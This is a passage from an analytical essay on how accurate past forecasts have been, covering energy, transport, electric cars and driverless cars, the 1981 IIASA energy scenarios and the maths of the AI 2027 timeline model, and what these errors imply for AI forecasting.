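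Projections of total demand were close partly because solar was still small. It supplied about 5% of the world's electricity in 2023, and how much energy people need depends little on which power stations supply it. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) found larger errors in other parts of the same data. The editions of 2006 to 2008 showed a massive increase in coal power, which the IEA had cut substantially by 2010, and its goal-based scenarios have had too much nuclear power since 2010. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook* reviewed the editions of 2000 to 2020 and also found too much fossil fuel and nuclear power and too little renewable energy.

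The IEA argues that nobody should read these numbers as forecasts. *Understanding GEC Model scenarios*, its guide to the model behind them, states that "These scenarios are not predictions", and the 2022 *Outlook* carries a similar warning. This defence is fair for errors caused by later policy changes.

Unexpected policy changes don't explain why the IEA's solar projections were too low for so long. The IEA updates its policy and cost assumptions every year, so each edition should correct for the previous year's surprises, and the remaining errors should be sometimes high and sometimes low. Instead, the projections were repeatedly too low. Policy also can't explain why the net-zero scenario includes little solar power, since that scenario already assumes strong policy. If a model optimizes for a low-cost way to meet a climate goal and still includes little solar power, it must contain costs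 or limits that make solar unattractive.

Lopez and colleagues are not neutral. Their research group expects a fully renewable world to have 63,400 GW of solar power, four times the IEA's figure for 2050. But that expectation doesn't affect the comparison between old projections and the solar capacity installed since.

The solar error and the errors in projections of total American energy use need different corrections. The solar error came from the model itself, so analysts could have found and fixed it. The errors in total energy use came largely from outside events, and they changed direction. Raising the EIA's projections in 2002 to correct for twenty years of low figures would have made them worse. In AI forecasting, past underestimates are a good reason to raise the next forecast only if someone can identify the cause and show that it is still present.

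### The internet's electricity use

Forecasters can also greatly overestimate how much electricity a new technology will use. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and all computers and related equipment about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

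Koomey and other researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the claim by multiplying the number of devices by their measured power use. They concluded that the 8% was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that an office computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. All office, telephone and network equipment together used about 3% of American electricity. Financial analysts and politicians kept repeating the original claim for years. In 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, far below the projected half.

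Huber and Mills made two mistakes. Their starting figure was wrong, so even a perfect growth rate would have left every later year eight times too high. They also assumed that electricity use would follow internet traffic, although each new generation of equipment handled far more traffic per watt. Projections of AI's electricity use can go wrong in the same two ways, so analysts have to get today's consumption right, and then estimate separately how fast the number of tasks will grow and how fast the electricity per task will fall. The starting figure is more reliable now than it was in 1999. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 is about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and no serious estimate is eight times that.

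### Building a range from past errors

Energy agencies usually publish a central case and a few alternatives, without probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) proposed using the size of past errors to draw a range around the next projection. Weather services draw the cone around a hurricane's expected track in the same way.

An analyst can estimate the uncertainty of a new projection from the errors of past ones. The analyst collects all earlier projections of one quantity, such as oil consumption, and compares each with the outcome. They then group the errors by how far ahead the projection looked, calculate the standard deviation of each group, and use it to put a normal distribution around the new projection. For prices, Kaack and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between projection and outcome, because a price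 can triple but cannot fall by more than 100%.

The table applies their standard deviations to a projection of 100 to give the range that should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

| Years after the last data | Oil consumption | Oil price | Natural gas price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 to 102 | 80 to 126 | 80 to 124 |
| 5 | 93 to 108 | 58 to 172 | 56 to 180 |
| 10 | 88 to 115 | 42 to 238 | 48 to 206 |

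If the projected oil price ten years from now is $100, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that the actual price, adjusted for inflation, will fall outside the range of $42 to $238.

Kaack and colleagues tested the method by pretending to stand in the past. They built ranges from the record up to 2002 and applied them to 18 quantities in the editions of 2003 to 2014. To compare the results with the EIA's scenarios, they used the continuous ranked probability score:

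score = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *x* or less, and *H*(*x*) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 at or above it. A lower score is better. If the outcome is 110, a forecaster who names only the number 100 scores 10. Giving equal chances to 100 and 110 lowers the score to 2.5, while giving equal chances to 100 and 120 lowers it to 5. Forecasters can therefore improve their score by admitting uncertainty, but a range that is wider than it needs to be makes the score worse.

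The bell curves built from past errors scored better than the EIA's scenarios for all 18 quantities, with at least 95% confidence. For nine of the 18, they were also the best of the four statistical methods tested. The actual outcome had fallen between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios only 14% of the time, so users who treat that band as the likely range will be wrong about six times out of seven. The scenarios are easy to beat on this test because the EIA mostly changes one assumption at a time and doesn't design them to cover the likely range.

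Shifting the central projection to correct for its past bias helped for only two quantities, coal production and household energy use. This fits the history of errors that last for years and then reverse. For ten of the 18 quantities, assuming no change was more accurate than the EIA's central projection. That result depends heavily on the period, when several quantities stopped growing, but it suggests that a projection should have to beat a naive guess before anyone relies on it.

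The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, but extreme errors became more common after 2005, according to the Carnegie Mellon count. It also uses a normal distribution, which makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they have been in energy, as Kaack and colleagues acknowledge. They recommended that the EIA publish the standard deviation of its errors. In its 2026 retrospective, the agency instead replaced its usual focus on percentage errors with charts of trends. It also released a data file covering most cases since 2005, so readers can still calculate the percentage errors themselves.

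### How long a record AI forecasters have

Ranges of this kind need a long series of projections made in a similar way, a consistently measured quantity, and enough time to observe the outcomes. The EIA has published more than thirty editions, mostly with two related models. Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors for each quantity one year ahead and 19 errors twelve years ahead, and they still called the sample very small. Errors from neighbouring editions also tend to be similar, so 19 of them contain less information than 19 independent errors.

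No AI forecaster has a track record close to this. Todd's scores cover only 18 months and little more than one surprise. The IEA has published detailed projections of AI's electricity use only since 2025, and their first important date is 2030. Surveys of AI researchers go back further, but they mostly ask when machines will reach some very high level of ability. Until that happens, we can tell only that the expected date has moved, not how wrong the forecasts were.

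The measures used to check forecasts also change. METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons fell when it enlarged its set of tasks. If someone forecasts a time horizon using the old tasks and checks the forecast against the new ones, part of the error comes from the change in METR's measurements.

Forecasting more often adds limited evidence about accuracy because the forecast periods overlap. Suppose a group forecasts the world's AI computing power every quarter from January 2027. By January 2030 it can check nine forecasts made one year ahead, but they cover only three separate years. It can check only one forecast made three years ahead, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation of the errors.

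Kaack and colleagues also tested a version that needs no earlier forecasts. It sets the range from how much the quantity itself has changed over past periods of one, two or five years. For many quantities it did nearly as well as the version based on past forecast errors, and they suggest using it when the forecasting record is short. For AI it works only a short way ahead, because six yearly figures for the stock of AI chips give five one-year changes but only one five-year change.

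The cost of computing is a better candidate for forecasting from past data, because people have recorded chip prices for decades and researchers can pool them with the costs of other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did. Revenue, chip sales and data-centre power are the next best, since companies will probably still measure them the same way in ten years. Forecasters have no comparable series for the abilities of AI systems.

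Forecasters can also build a track record sooner by pooling many short-term questions. A forecaster could give an 80% range for each of 50 quantities due within a year, such as prices, test scores and sales, and then count how many outcomes fell inside. If only 25 did, the ranges were much too narrow. The forecaster would have to choose questions that don't all depend on the same few models, or one surprise could push most of the outcomes outside their ranges.

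Even a good record leaves out events that have not happened yet. Since 2023, no war has cut off chips from Taiwan and no international agreement has halted the largest training runs, so a forecast range built from those years would give almost no weight to either. An American forecaster who built a range from the steady growth of the 1950s and 1960s would have been just as unprepared for the 1973 oil shock.

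## How well past transport forecasts held up

Energy agencies publish one set of national projections a year, but transport planners forecast traffic for every road and railway they propose. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of forecasts with actual vehicle and passenger counts, and check whether the errors depend on who made the forecast and why.

### New roads and railways

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) covered 210 projects in 14 countries. It compared the forecast officials had when they decided to build each project with traffic in the first year of operation. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) describes a later sample of 1,291 road projects, and *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied 164 large American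 public transport projects.

| Sample | Projects | Average difference between actual and forecast traffic | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways in 14 countries, opened 1969–1998 | 25 | −51% | 84% of projects fell more than 20% short |
| Roads in the same study | 183 | +9.5% | Half were off by more than 20% in either direction |
| Later road sample | 1,291 | −6% | 90% were between −38% and +37% |
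| American public transport | 164 | −25% | About 70% fell short |

The railway figure leaves out two German lines that carried far more passengers than expected. With those lines included, ridership was 40% below forecast. Bangkok's Skytrain is typical. Its planners forecast 2.5 times the actual traffic, so its platforms are too long for its shortened trains and spare cars are parked in the depot.

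The typical error in road forecasts, regardless of direction, was 17% in the later sample, compared with 28% in the 1990s. Some of this improvement comes from the mix of projects. About 90% of the projects in the later sample opened in 2003 or later, and many were resurfacing jobs on roads where planners could already count the traffic. For deciding how many lanes to build, the most important decision on a new road, 95% of the forecasts were close enough. On average, roads that opened before 2003 carried more traffic than forecast, and later ones carried less. Unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis explains only part of this change.

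American public transport forecasts have improved too. Ridership was about 52% below forecasts made before 2000 and 22% below later ones. The 2024 study links the change to new tools for checking forecasts in the federal grant programme. A general fall in ridership since 2012, partly due to ride-hailing apps, has offset some of the gain in accuracy.

In *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* (2021), Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues used past errors to put a range around new road forecasts, much as Kaack and colleagues did for energy. The 90% band in the table turns a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day into a range of 12,400 to 27,400.

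### Optimism, advocacy and selection

Unbiased forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, which is roughly what happened with roads. Rail forecasts were too high nine times out of ten. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) is named after the two usual explanations. Planners may be sincerely optimistic because they focus on their own plan and forget how similar plans turned out. They may also inflate the forecast because their project is competing for public money and would lose with a realistic one.

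Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that rail forecasts show deliberate bias. They collected the reasons that managers and researchers gave for forecasting errors in 234 projects. For railways, deliberately slanted forecasts ranked second. For roads, the main reasons were technical, such as outdated data on how many trips people make. These are opinions given afterwards, and people may prefer to blame somebody else's dishonesty. But rail planners do have a stronger incentive to slant forecasts, since rail projects usually compete harder for funds. *Study Finds Traffic Forecasts Consistently Overestimating Congestion* (Nicolai, 2014) reports that researchers from Denmark and Norway found that road forecasts also systematically exaggerated traffic growth and the congestion it would cause, which strengthens the case for building.

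*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) offers a third explanation, which requires neither delusion nor deceit. Suppose four proposed lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day, and honest planners forecast 7,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000. These forecasts are right on average, but if the government funds only the line with the highest forecast, ridership will fall 23% short. Researchers who study only completed projects will then find a bias toward overestimating demand, even though the planners had none.

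Selection probably explains some but not all of the rail shortfall. The average funded forecast was about double the true figure. Honest errors would have to be very large for selection alone to produce that, but only a quarter of the road forecasts were off by more than 40%.

### Starting from how similar projects turned out

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

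Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the expert's second answer. The planner chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and places the new project in the distribution of those differences. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this moves the best guess towards the group's average and widens the range around it. If promoters expect a new metro to carry 100,000 passengers a day, the rail results above suggest about 49,000, with a two-in-three chance of a figure between 21,000 and 77,000.

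*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A railway with the average overrun and the average passenger shortfall, which leaves it with 49% of its forecast passengers, would cost about three times as much per passenger as its promoters said (1.45 / 0.49).

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% before the rule to 5% for 39 transport projects approved after it. British officials set budgets that should be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American officials, who did not use the method, set budgets that should be sufficient 70% of the time, but 53% of their projects stayed within them.

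The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works. The 38% comes from an earlier review of 50 large public projects of many kinds, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. Park also counted only cost increases that came after the engineers had finished the design. The method works partly by adding money to the budget, so overruns shrink even if nobody has learned to estimate better. The average overrun was small, but individual British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the cost of any single project remained very uncertain.

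Flyvbjerg and Kahneman, who originated reference class forecasting, disagreed about whether it helps when forecasters slant the numbers on purpose. Flyvbjerg expected little from it in such cases, since those forecasters can also choose a flattering group of past projects for comparison. Kahneman thought it would still help if an independent body did the check. Park sides with Kahneman, based on British evidence that covers only costs. The British transport ministry does not apply the method to traffic, so its value for demand forecasts, where the rail errors were largest, remains mostly untested.

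*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) examines Denmark's project to replace all its railway signals. Parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner for it in 2009, with a budget based on reference class forecasting. By 2017 the managers expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. Themsen concludes that bias enters any estimate through the people who make it, including through their choice of comparison. One project cannot show that the method fails in general, but this one had few precedents, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that a reference class is hard to find for unfamiliar technology.

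Critics quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* dispute the evidence behind the method. They call the original sample unrepresentative. They also say the overruns are exaggerated, because the size of an overrun depends on which early estimate the researcher starts from.

### When driving stopped growing

A forecast for a single road depends on an assumption about national traffic growth. In 1989 the British government expected traffic to grow by 83% to 142% between 1988 and 2025. Its previous forecasts had been too low during the 1980s boom, and it published the new ones just as that boom ended. By 2019 traffic had grown by about 50%.

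British traffic was lower in 2012 than in 2007, yet the official 2011 forecast was for growth of more than 40% between 2010 and 2035. In 2015 the transport ministry switched to a set of scenarios, including one in which people kept making fewer trips. In 2022 it renamed the series "projections" and gave a range of 8% to 54% for traffic growth between 2025 and 2060. That range reflects the uncertainty but gives road planners little guidance on how many lanes to build.

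American forecasters were equally slow to react when driving stopped growing. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2007 and slightly less in 2013. Streetsblog SF's *Transpo agencies are terrible at predicting traffic levels* (2013) reports a review by the State Smart Transportation Initiative, which found that state and local agencies still justified wider roads by assuming that traffic would keep growing. Combined, the states' forecasts projected traffic growth of nearly 2% a year.

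In 2014 the Federal Highway Administration began using a national model that forecast growth in driving of less than 1% a year. Growth soon rose to about 1.5% a year until 2019. Driving then collapsed in the pandemic, and growth from 2012 to 2024 averaged about 0.8% a year. So the forecast looked too low after five years and about right after ten.

Danish forecasters made the opposite mistake earlier. Traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, so they adjusted their models as if the fall would last. When driving recovered in the 1980s, the average error of their road forecasts rose from 3% to 55%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call it "assumption drag" when forecasters keep an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

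### Electric cars

Early targets for electric cars were too high, and later projections were mostly too low. Governments set many of the early figures as goals, to encourage carmakers and buyers, but people quoted them as forecasts. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had an interest in slower adoption, and in 2015 it projected only 46 million electric cars on the world's roads in 2040.

| Where | Goal or projection | What happened |
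|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 million on the road by 2015 (President Obama, 2011) | Reached in 2018 |
| Germany | 1 million on the road by 2020 (government, 2009) | Reached in 2021 |
| China | About 20% of new cars by 2025 (government, 2020) | Passed in 2022, and about half by 2025 |
| World | Almost 15 million sales in 2025 (IEA, 2021) | More than 20 million |
| World | 46 million on the road in 2040 (OPEC, 2015) | Passed in 2024 |
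| United States | Half of new cars in 2030 (President Biden, 2021) | About 10% in 2025 |

Technology explains most of the underestimates. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $110 in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers learned to sell electric cars for less than petrol ones. The IEA's figure of 15 million also covered vans, buses and trucks, so the real gap was a little wider than the table shows.

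The American shortfall since 2025 comes mainly from policy, and monthly sales figures can be used to estimate the effect. North American sales were 44% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier (Krivevski, *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026*, 2026), but in October they were 24% higher than a year earlier (AsiaOne, *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October*, 2026). The federal tax credit ended between September and October 2025. If sales were similar in September and October 2026, they fell by about 55% when the credit ended (0.56 / 1.24 = 0.45). Part of that drop came from buyers rushing to purchase before the deadline.

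Policy does not fully explain the forecast errors. In 2022 Ford planned to build more than 2 million electric cars a year by the end of 2026, but it abandoned that deadline in 2023, while the credits were still available. Forecasters who assumed that the credits would last were wrong, but Ford also misjudged how many Americans wanted its electric cars at the prices it needed to charge.

In October 2026, European electric car sales were 36% higher than a year earlier, helped by subsidies, emission rules and more expensive fuel. Sales in China fell by 12% after the government began charging half the normal purchase tax on electric cars in January, while Chinese manufacturers exported a record of almost 600,000 cars. Sales in the rest of the world rose by 85% and were higher than North America's. Global sales for the first ten months were 17.5 million, up 5%. An analyst who assumed that sales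 would keep growing by about a fifth, as they did in 2025, would have forecast around 25 million for 2026. The total will probably be 21 or 22 million. That error is modest for one year, but it combines much larger regional errors that partly cancel out.

### Driverless cars

Predictions about driverless cars were predictions about AI, and many of them had dates.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
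|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would have access within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
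| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | Roughly a tenth of those trips in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

All five forecasts missed in the same direction, and all came from people whose companies were selling the technology or raising money for it. But the demonstrations behind the forecasts were real. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States. By August 2012 Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control, with a person ready to take over.

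The mistake was to treat such a drive as evidence that a company could remove the person. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about exp(−*r* × *n*). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe, a developer needs enough deathless miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

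*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in 2016. Google's 300,000 miles were about a thousandth of the requirement. Developers can learn much sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common, but a test drive of any practical length provides almost no evidence about rare disasters.

Driverless cars also spread slowly because Waymo had to map streets, test and satisfy local regulators in each new city. It carried a blind passenger alone through Austin in 2015, but took five more years to open its service near Phoenix and opened to everyone in San Francisco only in June 2024. One accident could also undo years of work. California suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's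 robotaxis a year later.

Since then the time between city launches has shortened sharply, at least for Waymo. The company served six American metropolitan areas in February 2026, with more than 400,000 rides a week, and 15 cities by late October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February, however, it had planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. New cities also start small. Waymo admitted riders gradually when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The Bloomberg fleet figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to a little over 3,600 cars, of which 2,100 are in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

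California publishes the most detailed record of Waymo's service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 rides a day in September, 50% more than a year before. Growth has been uneven, partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41% in the second. The cars no longer have a person behind the wheel, but staff at a remote centre helped them about 162,000 times, or four times per hundred rides. The rate per mile did not fall between the two quarters.

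Profit is taking even longer. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some unrelated businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Brin's forecast was too optimistic by about three years if the test is a public service in one suburb, and by about a decade if the test is a service available to residents of most large American cities, which still does not exist.

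### Which of these errors carry over to AI scenarios

The forecaster's interest in the result matters most, and it is harder to correct for in AI than in rail. A rail promoter always gains from a high forecast, so a reviewer can adjust every rail forecast downward. An AI company gains from a short timeline when it is raising money, but may prefer a long one when a legislature is considering strict rules. AI safety campaigners attract more attention with early dates, and people who sell training courses or consulting have their own interests in the forecast. A reader who doesn't know the circumstances of a forecast cannot tell which way to adjust it.

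Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be right. In Benjamin Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, company leaders did better than superforecasters and the public, who had much less at stake. Company leaders see unreleased systems and their own order books. The heads of driverless-car companies also had inside knowledge, but their forecasts were wrong by years. One plausible reason for the difference is that Todd scored mostly test results and revenue, while the car companies had promised a service that regulators, insurers and passengers would all accept. An insider's forecast of what a system will be able to do therefore deserves more trust than the same person's forecast of when others will rely on it.

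Forecast errors that fall mostly on one side are a useful sign of bias, though a weaker one for AI than for railways. If ten independent forecasts are each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that nine or more are too high is about 1%. Errors in forecasts for ten railways in different countries are fairly independent, but errors in ten forecasts about the same three AI companies are not.

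Selection affects scenarios much as it affects railways. If twenty groups write careful scenarios and journalists and officials pass on the two most dramatic, the public will see a biased pair even though no author was biased. A ministry that commissions scenarios because it already worries about AI, or hopes to attract AI investment, makes a similar selection before the scenarios are written.

Scenario writers can also repeat the mistake of confusing a demonstration with a service, by moving straight from a test score to effects on the whole economy. The lag between the two need not be as long as it was for cars, because a developer can copy software to every customer at once and many mistakes do little harm. The safety calculation gives a rough way to tell when the lag could be short. If a firm can accept one serious error in 10,000 invoices, it needs about 30,000 checked invoices without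 one. An AI system could process that many in a day, although people would need longer to check them. A hospital or power grid that can accept only one serious error in 100 million cases needs 300 million without one, which may take years however good the system already is.

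## When a detailed model adds false precision

A railway promoter gains from a high forecast, so a reviewer knows to correct it downward. Modellers with no such motive can still mislead people through false precision, which means giving results in more detail than the evidence supports. Two prominent examples, a world energy study from 1981 and the timeline model behind AI 2027, have drawn detailed criticism. The modellers responded in both cases, and some of their projections can now be compared with what happened.

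### The world's energy to 2030

IIASA, the institute behind the MESSAGE model, began studying the world's energy system after the oil shock of 1973. The study took seven years, involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries, and cost about $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, came out in 1981. Its best-known results were two scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low, each covering seven regions.

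Three models produced the numbers. MEDEE-2 turned assumptions about population, incomes, lifestyles and efficiency into energy demand. MESSAGE, an early version of today's model of the same name, found the cheapest way to meet that demand. IMPACT calculated how much investment, labour, land and water this would take. IIASA's published diagram shows the team using IMPACT's results to revise the original assumptions about growth, then repeating the process until everything was consistent.

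The team said that its scenarios were not predictions, but its leader, Wolf Häfele, drew "robust" conclusions from them in articles and lectures. One was that nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 in both scenarios. The physicist Bill Keepin, who had come to IIASA in 1981 to study the models, calculated that this would require finishing a large reactor every four to six days for 50 years. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) then asked how much of the result came from the models.

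### The same answer from a pocket calculator

Keepin tried to reproduce the supply side of the scenarios without running any model. He took the team's inputs to MESSAGE, assumed that each region would use its cheapest energy first, and plotted the result.

For one region, made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, the team had capped coal mining at 550 gigawatt-years of energy per year in 1980, 800 in 2000 and 1,000 from 2015. MESSAGE's output for coal mining was identical to these caps. Natural gas matched too, and oil differed only slightly.

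Electricity took a little more work. The team had given each source a cost per kilowatt-year, the energy that one kilowatt delivers by running all year. Hydropower cost $85, ordinary nuclear reactors $136, breeder reactors $143 and coal just over $150. The team had also limited how much new capacity of each type a region could add:

new capacity in this period = *γ* × new capacity in the last period + *g*

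Here *γ* sets how fast the additions can grow, and *g* is the amount added in the first period. Keepin used each source up to its limit, starting with the cheapest, until he met demand. His curves matched MESSAGE's until 2010 in the high scenario and until 2015 in the low one. After that, a penalty in the program for leaving coal plants idle slightly slowed the switch to nuclear power.

The spread of breeder reactors in the published graphs therefore came from *γ*, *g* and the year in which construction could start, all of which the team had chosen. The 1981 report called some of its inputs "guesstimates". The loop also did not work as the diagram implied. The report said that the link from IMPACT back to demand existed only in theory, and the price of Middle Eastern oil stayed fixed for 40 years in every scenario.

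Keepin tested only the supply side. He used the study's own figures for electricity and liquid fuel demand, so his test did not show how well the team had estimated demand.

### Three dollars in favour of the breeder

A fast breeder reactor makes fuel from the common form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly waste, so it needs far less mined uranium. In the high scenario for the same region, cheap uranium at $66 a kilogram runs out in 2005 and the price jumps to $110. This raises the cost of ordinary nuclear power from $136 to $146. Breeder power, at $143, is now 2.1% cheaper, so MESSAGE builds breeders as fast as the growth limit allows and phases out ordinary reactors.

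The date of that switch depended on how much cheap uranium the team assumed. In the low scenario for Latin America, cheap uranium was 1.6% of the total. Keepin calculated that at 8.7%, the region would have built no breeders before 2030. Nobody in the 1970s knew the world's uranium deposits well enough to tell those two figures apart.

Keepin also tested the low scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and, by his account, the ceiling on coal mining by 7%. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% in the original to zero, and coal's rose from 8% to 85%.

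IIASA had published its own cost test, in which doubling the cost of electricity from every source cut electricity demand by only 8%. This made the scenario look robust, but doubling every cost leaves the cheapest source cheapest, so the test could not show how much the energy mix depended on relative costs. A 1975 IIASA report on an earlier version of the model had found that one technology's share of energy supply could be anywhere from nothing to over 70%, depending on its assumed cost. The final report did not mention this finding.

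### The modellers' reply

In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, a reply to Keepin, Häfele and Rogner (1984) accused him of misunderstanding what the models were for. They said the team had used them to keep a large amount of data consistent across seven regions, not to forecast, and that the real analysis had gone into the ceilings. For coal, the team had asked experts how much Europe could mine, how much other regions would be willing to export and how much the harbours could handle. Häfele and Rogner argued that adding up the ceilings was simple only because other people had already worked them out.

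They also corrected Keepin's North American test. His 7% referred to total coal mined over 50 years, but he had raised the 2030 ceiling by almost 40%, from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatt-years. When they ran MESSAGE with nuclear costs 16% higher and the coal ceiling raised by 7%, nuclear power did not disappear.

However, their own tables show nuclear output in 2030 falling from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years and coal-fired output rising from 52 to 382. So a cost change well within the uncertainty of the time, combined with a slightly larger coal supply, removed two-thirds of the nuclear power. The rerun refutes Keepin's most dramatic number but supports his argument.

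Häfele and Rogner answered that the small cost gap for the breeder was deliberate. They expected ordinary reactors to run short of uranium around 2020 or 2030, so breeders would eventually be needed whatever the exact costs. That is a reasonable argument, and readers in 1981 could have judged it if the report had presented it as the basis for the breeders. But the published scenarios also gave the number of breeders Latin America would have in 2015, which can't be derived from that argument.

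In *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984), Leo Schrattenholzer, a member of the team, was franker about how the results arose. He wrote that many experts in the late 1970s doubted that supply could meet demand at all. The team raised the supply ceilings and lowered demand until supply could just meet it. This left very little room for optimisation, with MESSAGE choosing the cheapest of a set of nearly identical plans. Schrattenholzer recommended that modellers make their models "as small as possible".

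Some colleagues thought everyone in the field already knew this. *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) describes how they treated Keepin as a bright student who had yet to learn how analysis really works. Wynne found that both the study's publications about its models and outside experts' beliefs about them flatly contradicted the claim that everyone already knew. If only modellers know about a caveat, a minister who reads the summary cannot take it into account.

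### How the scenarios fared

*The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) compares the 1981 scenarios with energy use up to 1990 and with newer projections by other analysts. The low scenario had come closest to actual demand. For 2020 it gave 13.4 billion tonnes of oil equivalent, 5% above the sum of the 1992 median projections for the main world regions, while the high scenario was 56% above. The modellers had originally thought demand had an even chance of falling between the two.

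Nuclear power was the largest miss. The low scenario's figure for 2020 was at least three times the median of the 1992 projections. This compares projections with each other, not with the electricity reactors later produced, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. The modellers extended the trend in nuclear growth even though nuclear power already appeared to be growing faster than any earlier source in another IIASA model, which tracked how quickly new energy sources had replaced old ones.

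The low scenario's nuclear figures for the 1980s were accurate or a little low. Reactors take many years to build, so orders placed in the 1970s largely determined output in the 1980s. Someone checking the scenario in 1990 would therefore have found little wrong with its nuclear figures, even though they were about to become inaccurate.

In 1983 the institute published a new scenario without the high-growth case and with much less nuclear power. The low scenario projected total demand well, which is to the team's credit, but Keepin had criticised the mix of supply, particularly the nuclear share, rather than the demand figures.

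### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027 came with several supporting forecasts, including one of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. For this forecast, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic ran a simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they had chosen, and published the spread of dates.

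One of their two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. It started in 2025 from 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic judged that a horizon of 1.5 months of working time would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland put the threshold at 10 years. They gave roughly 40% probability each to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

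On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*t* = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so any number of doublings fits into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Solving for the horizon *H* after *t* months gives

*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *t* / 45)^(−6.58)

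where *H*₀ is the starting horizon and 6.58 is ln 2 / −ln 0.9. At 45 months the bracket is zero and *H* is infinite. *H*₀ only multiplies the result, so it cannot move that date.

The table shows how many months pass before the horizon reaches each forecaster's threshold, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. It leaves out the simulation's adjustment for AI speeding up research, which would make all the dates earlier.

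| Each doubling is shorter by | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

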